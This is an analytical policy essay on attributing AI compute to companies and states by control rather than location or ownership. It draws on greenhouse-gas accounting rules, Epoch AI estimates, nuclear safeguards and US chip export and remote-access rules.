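The table lists each party's usual powers over a large rented cluster. Contracts vary, and one company often fills several roles.

| Party | Start | Stop | See | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Can lease the chips out | Can end the lease, usually after notice | Contract and payments | To a new customer once the lease ends |
| Data centre operator | Can make the chips available | Can cut power or network access at once | Power use, billing and usage logs | Mostly idle chips |
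| Customer | Can launch any job it has the software for | Can halt its own jobs at once | Its own code, data and results | Between training and inference |
| Holder of the weights | Can run the model on any suitable chips | Can withdraw permission, but can't recall copies | Depends on who serves the model | Can move the model to other chips |
| Parent company | Through its subsidiary | Through its subsidiary | Whatever the subsidiary reports | Between its divisions |
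| State | Rarely, unless it owns the chips | By law, where it can enforce the law | What it can compel companies to disclose | Rarely |

To start a job, the owner has to lease out the chips, the operator has to keep them running, and the customer has to submit the job. If the job uses an existing model, someone also has to supply the weights. Any one of these parties can stop the job, so a single cluster has several controllers if control means a veto, but usually only one, the customer, if it means choosing the job.

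A regulator who wants to stop dangerous work should be interested in everyone who can block it, especially operators, who can act quickly and already keep records. Richardson and colleagues describe earlier proposals for operators to keep records, verify what AI companies say about their compute use, and enforce regulations. If the aim is to identify who determines the risk, there is a stronger case for naming the customer, because an operator can switch off a training run but didn't decide to start it.

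The customer can be hard to identify. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out again, which makes it both a customer and a provider. The party at the end of the chain chooses the workload, and the company that owns the chips may not know who that party is.

The parent company matters most for developers inside large technology firms. Google's compute serves its AI lab, Google DeepMind, as well as its products and cloud customers. Google can move chips between these uses, so DeepMind may decide which jobs run on its share without deciding how large that share is.

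### The control rules in company carbon accounts

National carbon inventories have no rule based on control, but companies' carbon accounts do. Most large companies that report emissions follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards from a partnership between an environmental research institute and a business association. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) sets out the current rules, which date from 2004. A company decides which operations belong in its account by choosing one of three methods:

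- Under equity share, it counts emissions in proportion to its share of the equity in an operation.
- Under financial control, it counts all the emissions from an operation if it can direct that operation's financial and operating policies in order to profit from it.
- Under operational control, it counts all the emissions if it or a subsidiary has full authority to introduce and implement operating policies there.

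We can apply these rules to chips instead of tonnes. Suppose a joint venture owns a cluster of 100,000 chips in country D. A cloud company from country A holds 60% of the venture and includes it in its financial statements. A state investment fund from country B holds the other 40%. The venture leases the whole cluster to an AI developer from country C, which decides what the chips do. The lease is short enough to stay off the developer's balance sheet.

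| Method | Cloud company (A) | State fund (B) | Developer (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Financial control | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Operational control | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

Depending on the method, the whole cluster counts toward country A or country C. No method assigns any of it to country D, where the chips are. Operational control comes closest to what attributing compute by control requires, because it can assign the chips to a party that owns no part of them.

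Even the last row of the table depends on which decisions count as control. The developer chooses the workload, but the operator may choose the cooling system and the electricity supplier, which have a large effect on emissions. GHG Protocol is considering a new definition of control that refers to policies and activities "particularly those that impact" greenhouse gas emissions. Under that definition, a carbon accountant might assign the cluster's emissions to the operator, while a compute accountant assigned the same chips to the developer. A compute rule can use a similar test, but it would have to be based on control over the workload instead of emissions.

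### Why company accounts don't add up to a total

Because companies can choose different methods, adding up their accounts can count the same chips twice or miss them. If the cloud company in the example uses financial control and the developer uses operational control, each reports 100,000 chips, and the total is 200,000. If they swap methods, neither reports any.

Carbon accountants partly deal with this by dividing emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and scope 3 those from the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products. Emissions that a company leaves out of scopes 1 and 2 because it lacks control can still appear in scope 3. The 2004 standard makes scope 3 optional, but the draft revision would require companies to report at least 95% of a defined set of scope 3 emissions. That should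 reduce the gaps, though more tonnes would then appear in several companies' accounts.

Double counting matters little in a company's carbon account, because the standard is meant to help a company manage its emissions and report them to outsiders, and two companies can both have good reason to track the same tonne. National accounts, by contrast, are partly meant to be added into a world total. The analogy between compute and company carbon accounts therefore holds up well on who is in control, but a government that copied the company rules would have to require everyone to use the same method before adding up the results.

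### The revision of the rules in 2026

In its December 2025 progress update, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Corporate Standard working group proposed dropping the equity share method. Only 2% of companies that publicly disclosed their emissions through CDP, a reporting platform, used it in 2023. Under the proposal, companies should normally use financial control, redefined to match the operations included in their financial statements. Where that gives an incomplete picture, they should separately report anything else under their operational control. Operational control would also remain available as a standalone method.

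The group also proposed replacing "full authority" in the definition of operational control with "power or practical ability", regardless of legal ownership. If several parties are involved, the one with the greatest power or practical ability to direct the operation would have control. This would help with rented compute, where the customer rarely has full authority but often has the most say over what the chips do.

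Leased equipment has proved harder to agree on. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026) sets out the three options that the group considered in July:

| Option | When the customer treats a leased asset as its own | The developer's short lease in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A, balance sheet | When the lease is on its balance sheet | Not its own |
| B, right of use | When it has the right to use the asset | Its own |
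| C, depends on the method | Option A under financial control, option B under operational control | Depends on the developer's choice |

Several members worried that option A would leave out equipment that a company controls in practice, because accounting rules exempt short and low-value leases. One member pointed out that a company could lower its reported scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing equipment instead of buying it, without changing the actual emissions. A compute account based on balance sheets would have the same weakness, since a developer could rent a large cluster through a series of short leases and report none of the chips.

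Each option has led at least one poll. Option A led among members who voted at the July meeting, with 13 of 42 votes. Once GHG Protocol added later survey responses, option C led with 16 of 49, against 14 for A and 11 for B. In August the group ranked the options instead, and GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026) records 11 first choices for B and 8 each for A and C. Twelve members put C last. The votes were provisional, and a task force was due to bring the group a final proposal in the autumn.

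At the July meeting, one member asked how to treat an asset with an owner, a leaseholder and a separate end user. The secretariat answered that the task force would look at such cases after settling the general approach. This three-way split is unusual for a building or a lorry but normal for AI chips, so carbon accountants have not yet worked out how to treat the case that matters most for a compute account.

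The working group had expected a public consultation in mid-2026 and a final standard by the end of 2027. In July, GHG Protocol announced that it would combine its company standards with one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It now plans to hold the consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final standard in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Until then, companies can keep using all three methods.

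### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It says its ownership data is meant to show which companies control AI compute, though it doesn't apply strict legal or financial tests of ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the data, because they own very little of the hardware they use.

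They rank much higher in Epoch AI's estimates of who uses the compute:

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

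OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 48% of the total in this table. Attributing compute by ownership would assign nearly all of that to their cloud providers. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

The ranges are wide partly because it is hard to separate a lab from its parent company. Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between advanced AI, advertising, cloud customers and other uses, and the boundaries aren't clear even in principle. A DeepMind research project might improve a Google product that has little to do with advanced AI. SpaceX's range is the narrowest of the five.

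For a national count, much of this uncertainty disappears, because all five developers are American, and so are the five largest owners.

### Models on a cloud partner's chips

A customer can also reach OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which run the models on their own chips. Epoch AI is unsure whether to count those chips towards the developer. They run the developer's model and may earn the developer money, but the developer may be unable to switch them to research.

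Epoch AI deals with this by following the companies' accounts. Anthropic pays for the compute and records all the revenue, so the estimate for Anthropic includes that compute. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, and before 2026 it recorded only 20% of the revenue, so the estimate for OpenAI leaves that compute out. (Under a new agreement in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives any of this revenue.) This is in effect a financial test of control, so two developers with the same practical power over a partner's chips can be treated differently because their accounting differs.

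Partner-hosted compute is large enough to affect comparisons. Epoch AI estimates it at roughly 10% of Anthropic's total and up to about 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

| Treatment of partner-hosted compute | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,743,000 | 1,190,000 | 68% |
| Left out for both | 1,743,000 | 1,071,000 | 61% |
| Included for both, high estimate for OpenAI | 2,179,000 | 1,190,000 | 55% |

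A test based on who can redirect the chips would not attribute partner-hosted compute to either developer, if neither has that power. This would leave out the developer's influence on what the chips can be used for. The cloud company controls the chips, but the developer trained the model and decided to let the partner offer it. If the model gave a user dangerous help, the developer's training would have made that possible, whoever paid for the electricity.

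Users also have some control over inference, because they write the prompts. A person asking one question directs a trivial amount of compute, but a company running a hundred thousand agents on a single project directs a great deal, even though it has leased no chips and holds no weights. While it is fairly clear who chose a training workload, the choice of an inference workload is shared between the customer, who decides what to ask for, and the company serving the model, which decides what to refuse.

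### American operators abroad

Richardson and colleagues studied the operator layer outside the United States. To find projects, they asked an AI search tool a standard question about each of the 193 countries on their list, then ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. A researcher checked every entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, totaling $360 billion in investment. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the study uses investment as a stand-in for compute.

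| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects but account for nearly half of the investment, because their projects tend to be large. In the data, 26 countries had investment from American operators but not Chinese ones, eight had investment from Chinese operators but not American ones, and five had both.

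The biggest weakness in the table is its last row, the projects with no identified operator. If American companies turned out to run all of them, their share of the investment would be 84% instead of 48%. The data on China is also thin, and the figures for Chinese operators are probably too low, according to their source. A dollar also doesn't always buy the same amount of compute, because construction costs differ and large buyers get discounts.

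Counting compute by operator instead of location would probably make the American share considerably larger. Suppose American companies run all the compute on American soil, an estimated 54% of the world's total, and 48% of the compute elsewhere. They would then operate about 76% of the world total (54 + 0.48 × 46). This is only a rough illustration, because it combines two quite different datasets, one of which includes planned projects.

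Neither figure shows who rents the compute. An American cloud company's data centre in Norway might run workloads all year for a Norwegian hospital or a French AI developer. The study identifies companies that a government could use to enforce its rules abroad, which is different from identifying who decides what the chips do.

### Territory, provider and chip supplier

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides a country's control over AI compute into three levels: how much compute is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The study applies this framework to nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market.

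ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, meaning groups of large, connected data centres, across the nine providers. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and nine of those countries had only chips suited to inference. The United States had 26 of the AI regions, China 22 and the EU 27. By the number of AI regions on its territory, the EU is therefore roughly level with the two leading powers, but regions vary in size, so the count is a poor measure of capacity.

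Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions run by their own providers, though the census leaves out smaller local companies. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, an American company that has them made in Taiwan. A country can therefore host a lot of compute that foreign companies own, and even its domestically owned data centres can be full of foreign chips.

Once a chip supplier has delivered its chips, it has less control over them than their owner or operator. It can refuse to sell more, and its home government can forbid further sales, but it can't normally choose what its customers compute, so its power is over future capacity. The third level is therefore useful for judging whether a country could keep expanding its compute if relations with the supplier's government broke down, but much less useful for deciding who is responsible for this year's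 training runs.

The customer is missing from all three levels. That makes sense in a study of sovereignty, where the concern is who could cut off a government's access to compute. But a government worried about what someone will do with compute needs to know who is using it. Commercial "sovereign AI" products mostly address the fear of losing access. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can give governments more domestic control, but often rearrange their dependence on foreign companies.

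### From a company to its home state

Even if the customer is known and everyone agrees that it controls the compute, attributing that compute to a state requires assigning the customer to a country. Lawyers can do this with tests such as the location of a company's headquarters, but those tests establish which state has a claim on the company, not whether that state can direct it.

Richardson and colleagues make the same distinction for data centres. A government with a legal claim over a data centre may still be unable to compel access to data or restrict how anyone uses the compute. Whether it can depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and international agreements. The United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, but these laws don't let either government control how anyone uses the compute.

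A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a company can resist its home government even on military matters. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

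A count by control would have assigned Anthropic's compute to the United States throughout the dispute. Yet the government could not get the terms it wanted, and the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument holds only if the company has control that the government lacks. It would therefore be misleading to treat Anthropic's compute as already available to the American military.

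The dispute is weaker evidence about what a government can prevent, because a government with little power to make a company do something can still have a lot of power to forbid it. The dispute concerned the terms on which Anthropic would supply a customer, and it doesn't show that the United States couldn't stop a training run if Congress outlawed it.

National carbon accounts rely on a state's power to regulate companies. Britain's inventory includes steelworks' emissions because the government can tax, inspect and regulate the steelworks, even though it doesn't decide how much steel each company makes. By the same reasoning, one could assign a developer's compute to its home state because that state can regulate the developer, whether or not it gives the developer orders.

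This is a reasonable defence of assigning companies to states, but it doesn't show why the home state should be the one chosen. The state where the chips are can regulate the data centre, and a state with many of the developer's users can threaten to close its market. If the power to regulate is enough, all three states have a claim, and the argument for counting by control is much weaker. Requiring the power to direct a company would leave many private companies' compute assigned to no state.

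Which compute to attribute to a state depends on the risk. Someone worried that a state will use AI for war or surveillance should count the compute that the state can direct, which includes its own supercomputers and the compute of any company that would follow its orders. Someone worried about an accident at a private developer, or a criminal misusing its model, should count the compute of every developer that the state could require to take more care. The second count would usually be much larger.

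### Joint ventures, shell companies and state funds

The company whose name is on a data centre may not own all of it. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some of the data centres it assigns to xAI, and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site, often through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a company set up to hold one project's assets and debts). A technology company may also own a cluster outright but have pledged it as security for a loan. The lender has no say in how the chips are used unless the company defaults.

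Equity share can always divide a joint venture because the shares add up to 100%, but it reflects who gets the profits rather than who makes the decisions. In the earlier example, it assigned 40,000 chips to a state fund that couldn't have started a job on them. Both control methods avoid this problem but have trouble with a venture that two companies own equally if neither can act without the other. The proposed carbon rule depends on identifying the party with the greatest power, and here there isn't one. An account could assign such a cluster to both partners, divide it between them, or assign it to the customer. The last option seems best for compute, since the partners' deadlock doesn't matter much if a third company is choosing the workload.

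Shell companies cause the opposite problem, since they hide a single controller. A developer could register a small company in another country and have it sign the lease. On paper the compute would belong to the second country, but the developer's staff would still choose which jobs to run. A test of practical power would correctly assign the compute to the developer, but to apply it an accountant would need to know who owns the shell company, who pays its bills and who has the passwords. Someone who set up the company to avoid a rule would try to hide all of these.

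Epoch AI's main estimate for China covers chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. Smuggled chips are in a separate estimate, and neither estimate includes the compute that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds. A count of who controls compute would have to include all three, but smuggled chips and rented compute are harder to observe than official purchases.

A government can help fund a data centre without controlling its compute. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, and these made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025. But companies seem to own most of these projects. Epoch AI likewise warns that its category for China doesn't mean the Chinese government owns the compute. A government that pays for part of a data centre may have reserved some of the compute for its universities,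 or may only want the jobs and tax revenue. Anyone attributing the compute would need the contract to tell which. Public supercomputers are easier to attribute, because the state often owns the machine and can decide who uses it.

### Can one definition give one answer?

A definition of control is more likely to identify a single party if it refers to a particular decision. For compute, the most useful decision to refer to is probably what the chips will work on. The controller would be the party that can change the workload without anyone else's permission.

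The definition also needs to specify a period of time. Anthropic can decide what the chips it uses at Colossus 1 do over the next week, but SpaceX can take them back within four months by giving notice. A parent company may let its subsidiary choose each day's jobs, but it can replace the subsidiary's managers within a month or two. The longer the period, the more control shifts from the customer to owners, parent companies and governments. A short period is suitable for describing who is doing what now, and a longer one for assessing who could build up a large concentration of compute.

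With both of these specified, most cases have a clear answer:

| Case | Who can change the workload within a week |
|---|---|
| Developer renting a whole cluster | The developer |
| Company using its own chips | The company |
| Model that a cloud partner serves on its own chips | Usually the cloud partner |
| Joint venture leased to one customer | The customer |
| Joint venture running its own jobs, with a veto for each partner | Nobody alone |
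| Shell company acting for a hidden developer | The hidden developer, if anyone can identify it |

The definition is therefore precise enough for most rented training clusters, which matter most for the largest runs. It works less well for inference, where it would leave out both the developer whose model is running and the user who wrote the prompt. It also identifies only a company, and doesn't settle whether that company's home state has enough power over it to be held responsible for what it does.

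Carbon accountants have been moving away from a single figure for similar reasons. GHG Protocol is developing a system in which companies would report their physical emissions, the emissions tied to their contracts, and the effects of their climate projects in separate statements. It already advises companies that want to start early not to net one statement against another. A compute record could similarly have separate columns for owner, operator and customer. The 100,000 chips in the joint venture would then appear once in each column, and no one would add the columns together.

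## Rules that already count compute or nuclear material by control

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, uses control to define what a state must open to inspection. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and Article III requires them to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". US export rules on AI chips also depend partly on who is behind a purchase or a lease. Both sets of rules combine control with location, and most of the counting is by location.

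### Territory, jurisdiction and control

The treaty gives no reason for listing all three, but each covers cases the others could miss. Territory covers most reactors and enrichment plants, whoever owns them. Jurisdiction adds places outside a state's territory where its law still applies, such as its ships on the high seas. This was a practical concern then, since West Germany had launched a nuclear-powered cargo ship, the *Otto Hahn*, in 1964. Control adds activities that a state directs in places where it may have no legal authority. Without "control", a state could keep its own territory free of suspicious plants and run one in a country that had not joined the treaty. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had already used similar wording, forbidding nuclear tests at any place under a state's "jurisdiction or control".

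The three criteria can overlap. If the government of country A runs a plant in country B, and both countries have joined the treaty as states without nuclear weapons, both must accept safeguards there. This overlap isn't double counting, because the formula determines which activities safeguards cover and doesn't divide the world's uranium between states.

Inspectors divide nuclear sites into areas and compare each operator's records with what they find there. They don't keep separate counts for territory, jurisdiction and control. Suppose a power company in country A sends ten tonnes of uranium to country B for enrichment. The company may still own the uranium, but under the standard safeguards agreement, responsibility for it passes to B by the time it arrives. B then reports the ten tonnes, and A no longer does.

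Control matters more for what states have to declare. States that accept the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997 must describe certain nuclear research that they fund, authorise or control anywhere, even if it involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can use the declaration to decide where to look, but they still need permission from the state where the laboratory is.

Some suppliers also keep their own records. Australia exports uranium only under agreements whose conditions still apply when the material moves to another country, so the same kilogram can appear in one state's safeguards account and in Australia's record of where its uranium has gone. American chip controls are more like Australia's record than like the NPT. The treaty is also limited as a model for compute because Article III binds only states without nuclear weapons. An agreement that exempted the leading AI powers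 in the same way would miss most of the world's AI chips.

### Headquarters and ultimate parents

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its chain of owners, is headquartered there. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, confirms that the requirement applies wherever the company itself is located. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway.

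The test addresses a common way around location-based rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. The test traces ownership up the chain, so it catches subsidiaries that are openly Chinese-owned, but not shell companies with hidden owners.

Until November 2026 the test applied to buying chips but not to renting them. The bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. So nobody could sell the chips to the subsidiary in Norway without a licence, but the data centre next door could rent them to it without one.

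### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other US rule to giving countries a compute budget. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, with most of its requirements due to take effect on 15 May. It required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any recipient in any country. Officials would consider the destination, the amount of compute and the recipient's security. The administration said it was allowing exports because foreign companies could find useful applications that American ones would miss, and because American developers might need large clusters abroad.

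The licence requirement had several exceptions. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* lists one for 18 allies and partners and another for small amounts of compute sent to any country not under an arms embargo. The small-order limit was 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. For most other countries, the rule set an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or 50,000 H100s.

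Companies could also apply for an authorisation that took their chips out of these national allocations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds, both of which depended partly on where a company was headquartered. A "universal" authorisation let companies from the United States and certain allies build data centres around the world. A "national" authorisation covered a single host country and was open, with some limits, to companies from anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries.

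The bureau gives the example of a company, ABC, that has no authorisation. Chips that ABC receives under an ordinary licence count against the host country's allocation. Once ABC has a national authorisation, it gets a separate allocation. The table assumes that ABC wants 20,000 H100s in a country with an allocation of 50,000.

| ABC's status | Chips ABC brings in | Counted against the country | Left for others |
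|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| National authorisation | 20,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

In both cases the country has 20,000 more chips within its borders. Its official figure would therefore have measured only the imports that no exception or authorisation covered, rather than the compute on its territory or the compute its own companies controlled.

Universal authorisations also limited where companies could put their compute. An American company that held one had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside the group of close allies. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 in one such country, more than the total of 50,000 allocated to everyone there without an authorisation.

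The rule also made the owner of the chips the applicant when several parties shared a data centre. The bureau recognised that different companies might own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the computer security and use the compute. If the chip owner couldn't vouch for everything, it had to name the other parties, and officials could ask them for written assurances. The customer might decide what the chips did without being responsible for the application.

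In May 2025, under President Trump, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, so none of this took effect in practice. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* gives the bureau's reasons, including the burden on industry and the anger of trading partners placed in a "second tier". *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes the year of confusion that followed over whether the older headquarters test still applied. The bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did.

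The US government formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the category that controlled model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the government kept one licence exception for chip manufacturing, and also kept the worldwide reach of a rule that applies US controls to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

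### The remote-access rule, step by step

The same document that ended the Diffusion Rule closed the gap for rented compute. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence when all of the following are true:

1. Someone exports advanced AI chips or servers, sends them on from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a country.
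2. That party knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides remote access to compute. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't escape by declining to ask.
3. The data centre will give more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.
4. The compute is for something other than a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

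Officials then decide applications case by case. The data centre can be in any country. Mixing the chips with foreign-made equipment makes no difference, because the rule has no minimum share of American content.

The 12,000,000 TPP can be at one data centre or spread across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator rents H100s at two sites to the same Chinese company, the chips at both sites can count together towards that total, provided the sites are linked in this way.

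| H100s rented to the Chinese company | Are the sites linked? | TPP to compare with the threshold | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 at site 1 | – | 9.5 million | No |
| 600 at site 1, 200 at site 2 | No | 9.5 million and 3.2 million, separately | No |
| 600 at site 1, 200 at site 2 | Yes | 12.6 million | Yes |

Renting another 5,000 chips at either site to a French company would not change the table. Links between sites matter because a developer can train one model across several sites, as was done with GPT-4.5. But a company could rent 600 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres, 6,000 in all, without triggering the licence requirement. Those chips would be awkward to use for one large training run but adequate for a lot of inference.

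The rule is less clear about several customers at one site. If two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 400 H100s, their total is above the threshold but neither passes it alone. The bureau's introduction refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Adding the start-ups together would make sense if the concern were their shared nationality, but not if it were how much compute one actor can direct.

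The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre starts by serving European customers and later gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence, even if that party had nothing to do with the original export. A new lease can therefore trigger the licence requirement even though no chip has moved. A count by control needs this kind of event-based reporting, but the rule provides it only for customers from the listed countries.

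Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the stated threat is to their supply of new chips.

A separate part of the rule depends on destination. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to someone other than the buyer. This requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, and it has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as someone files monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after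 consulting other officials.

### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP?

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The number of chips at the threshold is then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, is rated at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 and puts the threshold at about 333 chips. Nvidia announced its newer Rubin chip with a training speed of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, or 140,000 TPP, which would lower the threshold to about 86 chips. It would take two racks of 72 Rubin chips each to exceed that.

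The threshold is low compared with what leading developers use. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, slightly less than the EU's threshold for a single model, and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of this size could still run many copies of an existing model, fine-tune one or test new training methods. The low threshold makes more sense if the bureau is worried about those uses as well as training the largest models, and the bureau says it wants to restrict compute for both training and running advanced models.

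The threshold is in TPP, so it doesn't need revising each time a faster chip appears. But like the FLOP thresholds, it doesn't account for better training methods. TPP also favours low-precision arithmetic. A Rubin chip's rating depends on its 4-bit speed, so a developer whose training method needs 16-bit operations would get less out of the chip than the rating implies.

### What the remote-access rule counts

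Under the rule, the treatment of 12,000,000 TPP in a Malaysian data centre depends on the customer's headquarters, not on the building, its operator or the owner of the chips. This is close to attribution by control, but headquarters are only a proxy for control. The rule would treat the compute of a Chinese-owned laboratory in Paris as Chinese even if the laboratory chose all its own workloads. A company that moved both its headquarters and its parent company from Shanghai to Singapore might no longer meet the headquarters test, even if the same people in Shanghai still chose the workloads. To limit this problem, the bureau requires data centres and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries.

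The legal duty falls on exporters, owners and operators rather than on the customer. The United States can't easily order a company in Shanghai to stop a training run, but it can withhold chips from the data centre that would host one. It therefore depends on those intermediaries to identify the customer. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users. If they do, they will hold much of the information needed to attribute compute by control.

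The five-country licence suggests that the government doesn't expect this to work everywhere. If exporters could always identify the final customer, a list of risky destinations would add little. The list treats location as a warning sign where control is hard to see, while the exemption for American companies treats headquarters as a sign of trust. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows why officials might want both. According to the Associated Press, it provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A count by location would put its Malaysian chips under Malaysia and a count by operator would put them under Singapore, but neither would show the Chinese customers.

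This is useful evidence that a government can base a working rule on control, but weaker evidence that states should divide up the world's compute that way. Nobody adds the rule's results into a Chinese total, and a site with 700 H100s for Chinese customers may go uncounted while one with 800 needs a licence. An equally large cluster rented to an American or French company doesn't count at all, however dangerous its work. The rule reflects one government's concern about a group of foreign companies. Neither China nor the countries that host the data centres have agreed to it. The Diffusion Rule did set national figures, but it based them on where chips went, with exceptions for trusted companies.

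### Objections and replies

Morrison Foerster calls several of the bureau's claims about existing data centres "significant but contestable". For years the bureau's published advice was that export controls did not cover cloud access, and operators signed contracts on that basis. The bureau replies that the new control is a logical extension of the headquarters test, which already covered sales to the same companies. That is a good argument for regulating new leases, since it would be odd to forbid selling chips to a company but allow renting it the same chips for three years. It is less persuasive for leases that were lawful when signed. The 90 days and the focus on future exports only partly solve this problem.

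Operators must also decide how far to investigate. The rule covers indirect access, so a data centre may have to ask about its customers' customers. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reported that Nvidia had warned buyers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. A cautious operator might refuse all Chinese customers, including those far below the threshold. The threshold and the exemption for recommender systems are meant to spare ordinary business, but an operator can benefit from them only if it is confident in its count. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites in the public consultation, which is open until 19 January 2027.

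The exemption for recommender systems is also hard to police. Chips that run video recommendations for a Chinese social media company don't count towards the 12,000,000 TPP, but they would if the company switched them to training an advanced model, and the operator might not notice the switch.

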